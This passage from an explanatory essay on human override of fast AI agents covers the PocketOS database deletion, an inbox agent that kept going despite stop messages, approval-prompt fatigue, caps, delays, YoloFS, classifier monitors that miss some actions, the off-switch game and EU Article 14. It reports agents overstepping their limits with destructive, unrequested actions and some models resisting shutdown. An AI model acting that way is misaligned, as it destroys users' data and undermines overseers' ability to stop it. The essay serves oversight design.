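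The number of actions depends partly on design. OpenClaw's agent first searched for 20 emails at a time, which left frequent gaps in which a message could have reached the model. A single command that loops until the inbox is empty leaves no such gaps. If the software cannot interrupt a running command, hundreds of small deletions effectively become one large deletion for the user.

Whether an agent's actions can be undone matters as much as how many it takes. The Daily Star cites a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unwanted messages after a software engineer, Chris Boyd, gave it access to his iMessage account. Stopping it after 100 would have prevented the rest, but Boyd could not have unsent those 100. By contrast, if the command that deleted the database had gone through the same 48-hour delay as a deletion on Railway's website, Crane, who raised the alarm within 10 minutes,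 would have had nearly two days left to undo it.

Therefore, only the PocketOS case is a good example of an agent acting too fast for the people responsible for it. Yue responded while there was still email to save and lacked only a working stop command. Her experience supports building a better live override as much as deciding everything beforehand.

### Faults in the model and around it

It is tempting to blame the model for both incidents, but several other things had to go wrong too.

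| Source of the fault | Inbox | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Model | May have carried on despite messages to stop | Chose a deletion nobody had requested, with a token meant for another job |
| Permissions | The agent could remove email when it only needed to read it | The token covered the whole account |
| Interface | The stop command needed exact words | The API deleted the volume at once, without confirmation |
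| Infrastructure | Compaction could drop the user's conditions | The customer lost access to the backups along with the data |

The model's fault is clearer at PocketOS. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and a careful engineer who found a stray token would have asked before using it. Crane stresses that the company was paying for Anthropic's flagship model and had given it explicit safety rules. A better model would make this mistake less often, but people may give an agent more access when it makes fewer mistakes, as Yue did after several weeks of success. She called this a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

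Permissions were the easiest thing to get right in the inbox case. Yue wanted suggestions, which an agent can make with a login that lets it read email but not move it. With that login, the agent could have lost the instruction to wait without doing any harm. But the login would have made the agent less useful later, when Yue wanted it to carry out the suggestions she had approved.

At PocketOS, a narrower token or a delayed deletion could have prevented the outage without any change to the model. Crane blames Cursor and Railway for most of what happened, and Railway has in effect accepted part of that blame by making changes. But PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and its only other usable backup was three months old. Crane's defence that the token's power was not apparent is reasonable for the exposed token but doesn't explain the old backup.

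The length of the outage was a separate failure. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Yet Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told ABC News that the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. Crane had tagged Cooper publicly within 10 minutes and quoted a reply from him, so it is unclear why they were not in contact until Sunday. The data could have been restored before the rental companies opened on Saturday morning.

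## Ways to build human override into fast AI agents

The damage in both 2026 incidents depended on how fast the agent acted, how long people took to stop it and how much each action destroyed. Multiplying these gives a rough upper bound on the harm an agent can do before a human response takes effect:

harm ≤ action rate × oversight latency × loss per action

If an agent deletes five files a second and its user needs 90 seconds to notice, understand and stop it, it can delete 450 files. If the software caps deletions at ten a minute and spaces them evenly, the agent can delete 15 in that time. If the software instead allows ten in each clock minute without spacing them, the 90 seconds can overlap three clock minutes, and the agent can delete 30.

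Engineers can reduce any of the three factors. The table applies several changes, one at a time, to the same agent and user.

| Change | Files deleted before the stop takes effect | Files lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 450 |
| A stop button that cuts the latency to 20 seconds | 100 | 100 |
| A cap of ten deletions a minute | 15 | 15 |
| Deleted files stay recoverable for 48 hours | 450 | None, if the user recovers them in time |
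| A login that cannot delete files | None | None |

The bound does not protect against a single irreversible action, because the formula treats harm as building up steadily. One command can destroy a whole database, as happened at PocketOS, but for an agent that sends one such command an hour, the formula gives a loss of only a fortieth of a database in 90 seconds. Someone has to approve or reject such an action before the agent takes it, or the service has to make it reversible.

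### What users do with approval prompts

The obvious way to make that decision is to ask a person for approval. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code did this by default before running commands, and Anthropic has published figures on how people responded.

Anthropic reports that users approved 97 percent of the prompts. That alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably safe. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

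The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing the prompts. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a safeguard that requires a person's approval hundreds of times can produce a worse outcome than one that requires it five times, because by the three-hundredth request the person is approving out of habit. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not a study of people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured. Fewer prompts would solve only part of the problem, because the testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

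Many users stop looking at approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them. In 31, some of which may be among those 80, the user saw a prompt that did not explain what the command would do.

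People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

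The interruptions are weak evidence that those users would stop a harmful action in time. In 32 percent of cases, the most common kind, users interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 percent interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem. The longest turns last more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen that long.

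Users pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents and 3 percent of the commands. Plans are easier to read and arrive less often. However, many users probably reject plans because they want something different, not because they see a danger. Approving a plan also leaves the agent to decide the details, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

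An agent can also stop to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code does this over twice as often in highly complex tasks as in very simple ones. Asking helps when the agent recognises that it is uncertain, but the agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion was harmless, so it did not ask.

### Asking only about irreversible actions

Approval could work better if agents asked for it only before irreversible actions, which would make requests rare. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would need to ask about four times. Claude judged each action from its context, and nearly half of the sample was software work. An agent that handles payments or correspondence would have to ask much more often.

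Someone has to decide in advance which of an agent's actions need human review. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists financial transfers, deletions, permission changes, credential handling and messages to outsiders, and recommends an explicit rule for each. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's service for building agents offers two forms of review, a plain confirmation and one that lets the person change the details before the action goes ahead. If an agent proposes to pay £9,000 on a £900 invoice, the second option lets an accountant correct the amount.

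The wording of the approval prompt matters too. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, although the script could do almost anything. At PocketOS, a person might have quickly approved a prompt that showed only the command, but would have been much less likely to approve "delete the live database" by accident, because the job concerned a test copy.

The service that holds the data can write that prompt better than the agent can, because the service can look up what the storage contains and who is using it. An agent that wrongly identifies the data as test data will describe the deletion as harmless.

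### Delays, narrow logins and caps

An enforced delay gives people a long time to veto an agent's action. When an agent deletes something, the service hides it, sends a notice and erases the data only after a set deadline. Railway now does this, with a 48-hour delay, when a program deletes storage. A bank could hold an unusual payment in the same way.

The delay has to be longer than the oversight latency, most of which is the time people take to notice a problem. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, users noticed it immediately in 83 percent and later in 10 percent. In the rest they never noticed, usually because passwords or keys had been stolen silently. Public reports probably overstate how quickly people notice, since people who notice nothing seldom write a report. Weekends matter too, because if an agent deletes an archive at 5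 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

Delays force the service to store data that the customer no longer wants, and they can hold up a payment that a supplier needs today. Delays also don't help with a leak, because nobody can make a stranger forget a password they have seen.

Logins with limited permissions prevent the action altogether, as a read-only login would have done for Yue's inbox. A sandbox, a closed environment with access to only some files and services, applies similar limits to everything the agent does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs.

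In the misuse reports, 42 percent of the harmful cases and demonstrated attacks reached outside the project the agent was working on, where a sandbox could have blocked them. The others stayed inside the project, where the agent needed access to do its job. Strict limits also tempt people to remove them. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90 percent of the project.

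A rate cap is less disruptive, because ordinary work continues below it. A cap on files deleted or money paid protects more than a cap on commands, since a single command can delete a folder of 10,000 files. But a cap also slows legitimate bulk work. At ten deletions a minute, clearing 3,000 old emails takes five hours, which hardly matters overnight but would annoy someone waiting at the screen.

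### Changes that wait for review

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that sits between an agent and the computer's files. It lets the agent work at full speed on changes that are not yet final.

1. The agent runs a command that changes or deletes some files.
2. YoloFS leaves the originals alone and stores the changes separately. It shows the agent the files as if the changes had already happened.
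3. After the command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists what changed.
4. If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot.
5. At the end, the user sees all the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

Reading a secret is irreversible, so YoloFS pauses a command that tries to read a file containing one and asks the user whether to allow it. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can also save the answer as a rule, which then covers every command that touches the file.

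The researchers gave agents 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For instance, a tool meant to check code style also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three it accepted the changes, including a deleted folder of source code, but the user could still discard them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the agent completed slightly more tasks with YoloFS.

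The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. A program stood in for the user, and nobody tested whether a real person would have spotted the three bad changes. After a long session, users could do the final review as carelessly as they would answer the prompts it replaces. The review still has advantages over the prompts because users see effects instead of commands and nothing gets worse while they think.

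Undo would have helped many of the people in the misuse reports. In 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully repair the damage. But YoloFS covers only the files on one computer. It could not have saved the PocketOS database, which was stored with a cloud provider, and no system can take back an email once someone has read it. Each outside service has to build its own form of undo.

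### Permission that expires, and a stop outside the agent

A login can also expire unless a person renews it, which limits an agent even when nobody is watching. An agent that deletes five files a second can delete at most 3,000 under a ten-minute login, even if its user has fallen asleep. Without the time limit, the oversight latency would be as long as the user slept.

A permission that expires after ten minutes would not interrupt most turns in Claude Code. But an eight-hour overnight job would need 48 renewals, and the user would soon write a program to supply them, which would remove the protection. A longer permission with a low cap on deletions would suit that job better.

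When an agent's permission expires, the software should finish or reverse the step in progress before it halts, which is the agent's fallback state. If the agent is moving customer records from one database to another, a sudden stop could leave half of them in each. Engineers can test the fallback beforehand by letting the permission run out at awkward moments.

An emergency stop must, above all, bypass the model. Yue's messages failed because they went into the same conversation as everything else. A separate button can make the surrounding software block new commands, end those already running and cancel the agent's logins. Cancelling the logins matters because the agent may have started work on other computers, and that work would continue after the first computer stopped.

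A pause button is also useful because it keeps the agent's work intact. The user can press it on a vague suspicion and lose only a minute if the suspicion is wrong. The Patriot crews couldn't pause so safely, since holding fire against a real missile could have killed people. But either kind of button shortens only the last steps of the oversight latency, because someone still has to notice that something may be wrong before pressing it.

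### Automatic checks on each action

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, examines each action before it runs. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

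The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own mode, so the tasks may have differed. In one case at Anthropic, the check stopped an agent that was about to shut down hundreds of chips during training.

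Monitors miss some harmful actions, and Willison points out that this classifier missed 11 percent. Anthropic's figures suggest that having a person review whatever the classifier allows would add little. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so their review would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognise too. A cap or a delay is a better second defence because it works without anyone recognising the danger.

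The classifier is only partly an independent monitor. It gathers some information of its own. For example, it checks whether a project contains unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. But the same company builds the agent and the classifier, so they may share some mistakes.

Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves, even though people did so badly in the study. Someone who examines one important change a week is in a very different position from someone clicking through a fiftieth prompt.

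### Five differences from DART

Unlike DART, an AI agent can usually slow down. A company's agent that needs permission to delete a database, for example, can wait until morning and delete it then. For work like this, people have much less reason to give up live approval than DART's engineers did. One objection is that waiting costs money. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted the automatic check produced about 25 percent more code changes, though those customers may have been unusually active to begin with. As in electronic trading, a firm that slows down alone may lose business to faster ones. This is a good reason to make agents wait less often, but it does not justify skipping approval before rare, irreversible actions, where waiting costs very little.

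Agents' tasks are also much more varied than DART's. DART's team simulated one approach to one asteroid more than 10,000 times. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, because people build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. They add that thorough testing would cost too much for most organisations that use agents.

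However, a limit can work without a simulation of the task. An automatic destruct system on a rocket has to calculate where the wreckage would fall, but it doesn't have to diagnose the engine fault. Similarly, a rule against deleting live data applies whether the agent is fixing a bug or writing a newsletter. But the same effect can be harmless in one task and ruinous in another. In the YoloFS tests, the agent accepted the deletion of a source folder because it looked like a normal part of the job. Zhong and colleagues conclude that rules fixed entirely in advance don't suit agents, and they let users add rules during the work. Their conclusion counts against the strong version of the argument from DART, in which people settle everything before the agent starts.

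A third difference is that an agent, unlike DART's thrusters, can have preferences, and it may ignore a stop command or act to prevent one. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would have a reason to be corrigible. In the game, a person can press the robot's off switch, and the robot can disable the switch. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

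Suppose the robot is evaluating an action that has a 60 percent chance of gaining the person 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing the person 10.

- If it disables the switch and acts, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it leaves the switch working, the person stops the bad actions and allows the good ones, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

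The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting for the person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make machines suitably uncertain about their goals.

The result depends on the person choosing well. In this example, if the person makes the wrong choice more than 40 percent of the time, the robot does better by acting alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person is fallible, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but the proof does not show that uncertainty is enough.

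Speed weakens the argument further. If waiting for the person loses more than 4 points, as it does for a fast agent with a slow supervisor, acting at once is better than asking, even when the person always chooses correctly.

Other approaches try to design the robot's goals so that it has no incentive to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say earlier work of this kind, by Soares and others, makes the robot at best indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off. Unfinished tasks have already led some advanced models to resist shutdown, according to work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing how agents respond to shutdown.

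An external stop does not need the agent's consent. Once a service cancels an agent's login, it rejects the agent's commands, whatever the agent is trying to do. This works only if the agent cannot change the control. YoloFS, for instance, accepts new rules and permissions only from the user. A stop is much less certain to work on an agent with an administrator's login to the whole system.

DART was also a single spacecraft with a whole team watching it, whereas one person may supervise many agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which people can no longer keep up "oversight saturation", and warns that it can set in unnoticed, long before anything fails. If each agent asks four questions an hour and a proper answer takes two minutes, seven agents occupy 56 minutes of every hour. An eighth brings the total to 64, so the backlog grows by four minutes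 an hour. By the end of an eight-hour day, answers arrive about half an hour late, unless the supervisor starts approving without reading.

Running many copies of an agent makes some safeguards easier, though. A company can try a new agent on one account before giving it to a thousand, while DART had a single attempt. The company can also cap the agents' combined actions, which is necessary because a hundred agents that each stay within ten deletions a minute can together make 1,000 deletions a minute.

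DART put nobody in danger, and if it had missed, NASA would have borne most of the loss. At PocketOS, customers of the car rental companies that had bought the software could not find their bookings. These customers had not chosen the agent or seen its permissions. A developer who carries only part of the risk will tend to allow too much of it. Suing or leaving helps customers only after the damage is done, and only if they can tell who caused it. Rocket companies cannot decide alone how much risk to impose on people under the flight path, nor can brokers decide alone whether to check their orders. There is a good case for applying the same rule to developers whose agents can seriously harm outsiders.

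### When waiting helps an attacker

Cyber defence is probably the strongest case for letting an agent act before a person approves. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November 2026 that the speed and nature of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested AI tools had enabled it, though the investigation was not finished. The government had set aside £500 million for purposes including AI-powered defences.

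An intruder who copies a gigabyte of records a minute will have 15 gigabytes if the defenders take 15 minutes to approve a response, but almost nothing if software disconnects the affected computer within a second. The attacker determines how quickly the defenders must act, as the missiles did for the Patriot crews, so the defenders cannot gain time by slowing their own agent.

However, a defensive agent that can disconnect computers can mistakenly cause the kind of disruption an attacker would. If it wrongly isolates one computer in a thousand each day, a hospital with 10,000 computers loses ten a day. This is a nuisance if they are in offices and staff can reconnect them within minutes, but dangerous if one of them is monitoring a patient.

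One system can address both concerns. Disconnecting an office computer is quick and reversible, so the agent can do it alone, with a cap on how many it may isolate in an hour and a list of machines it must never touch. Repairing damage is usually much less urgent than containing an attack, so wiping a computer or rebuilding a server can wait for approval. If an attack spread to hundreds of computers at once, the cap would prevent the agent from isolating them all, and the hospital would have to decide beforehand whether it feared that more than a mass disconnection by mistake.

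### The stop requirement in European law

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

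These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. The provider can build the measures in, leave them to the organisation using the system, or do some of each. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which misled the Patriot crews.

The rule does not yet apply. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, applies it from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some systems for recruitment and law enforcement. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October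 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by that update.

Even once it applies, Article 14 will not cover most of these agents, because tidying an inbox or editing code is not normally a high-risk use. It also sets no time limit for human intervention. An agent like the one at PocketOS could have a working stop button and still delete the database before anyone pressed it. A regulator could object that a stop that always comes too late fails the requirement for effective oversight. A standard could make this explicit by having developers measure the oversight latency and compare it with the decision window.

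Article 14's wording allows most of the designs above. "Reverse" covers undo, and "a safe state" requires developers to think about the fallback. The article does not require approval of every action, which Anthropic argues would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its strictest approval rule applies to AI that identifies people from biometric data. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

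Britain is seeking an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, Burnham called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and proposed four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, but the guardrail also applies to an agent with access to a company's database. A stop button does not help people notice or understand that such an agent is going wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
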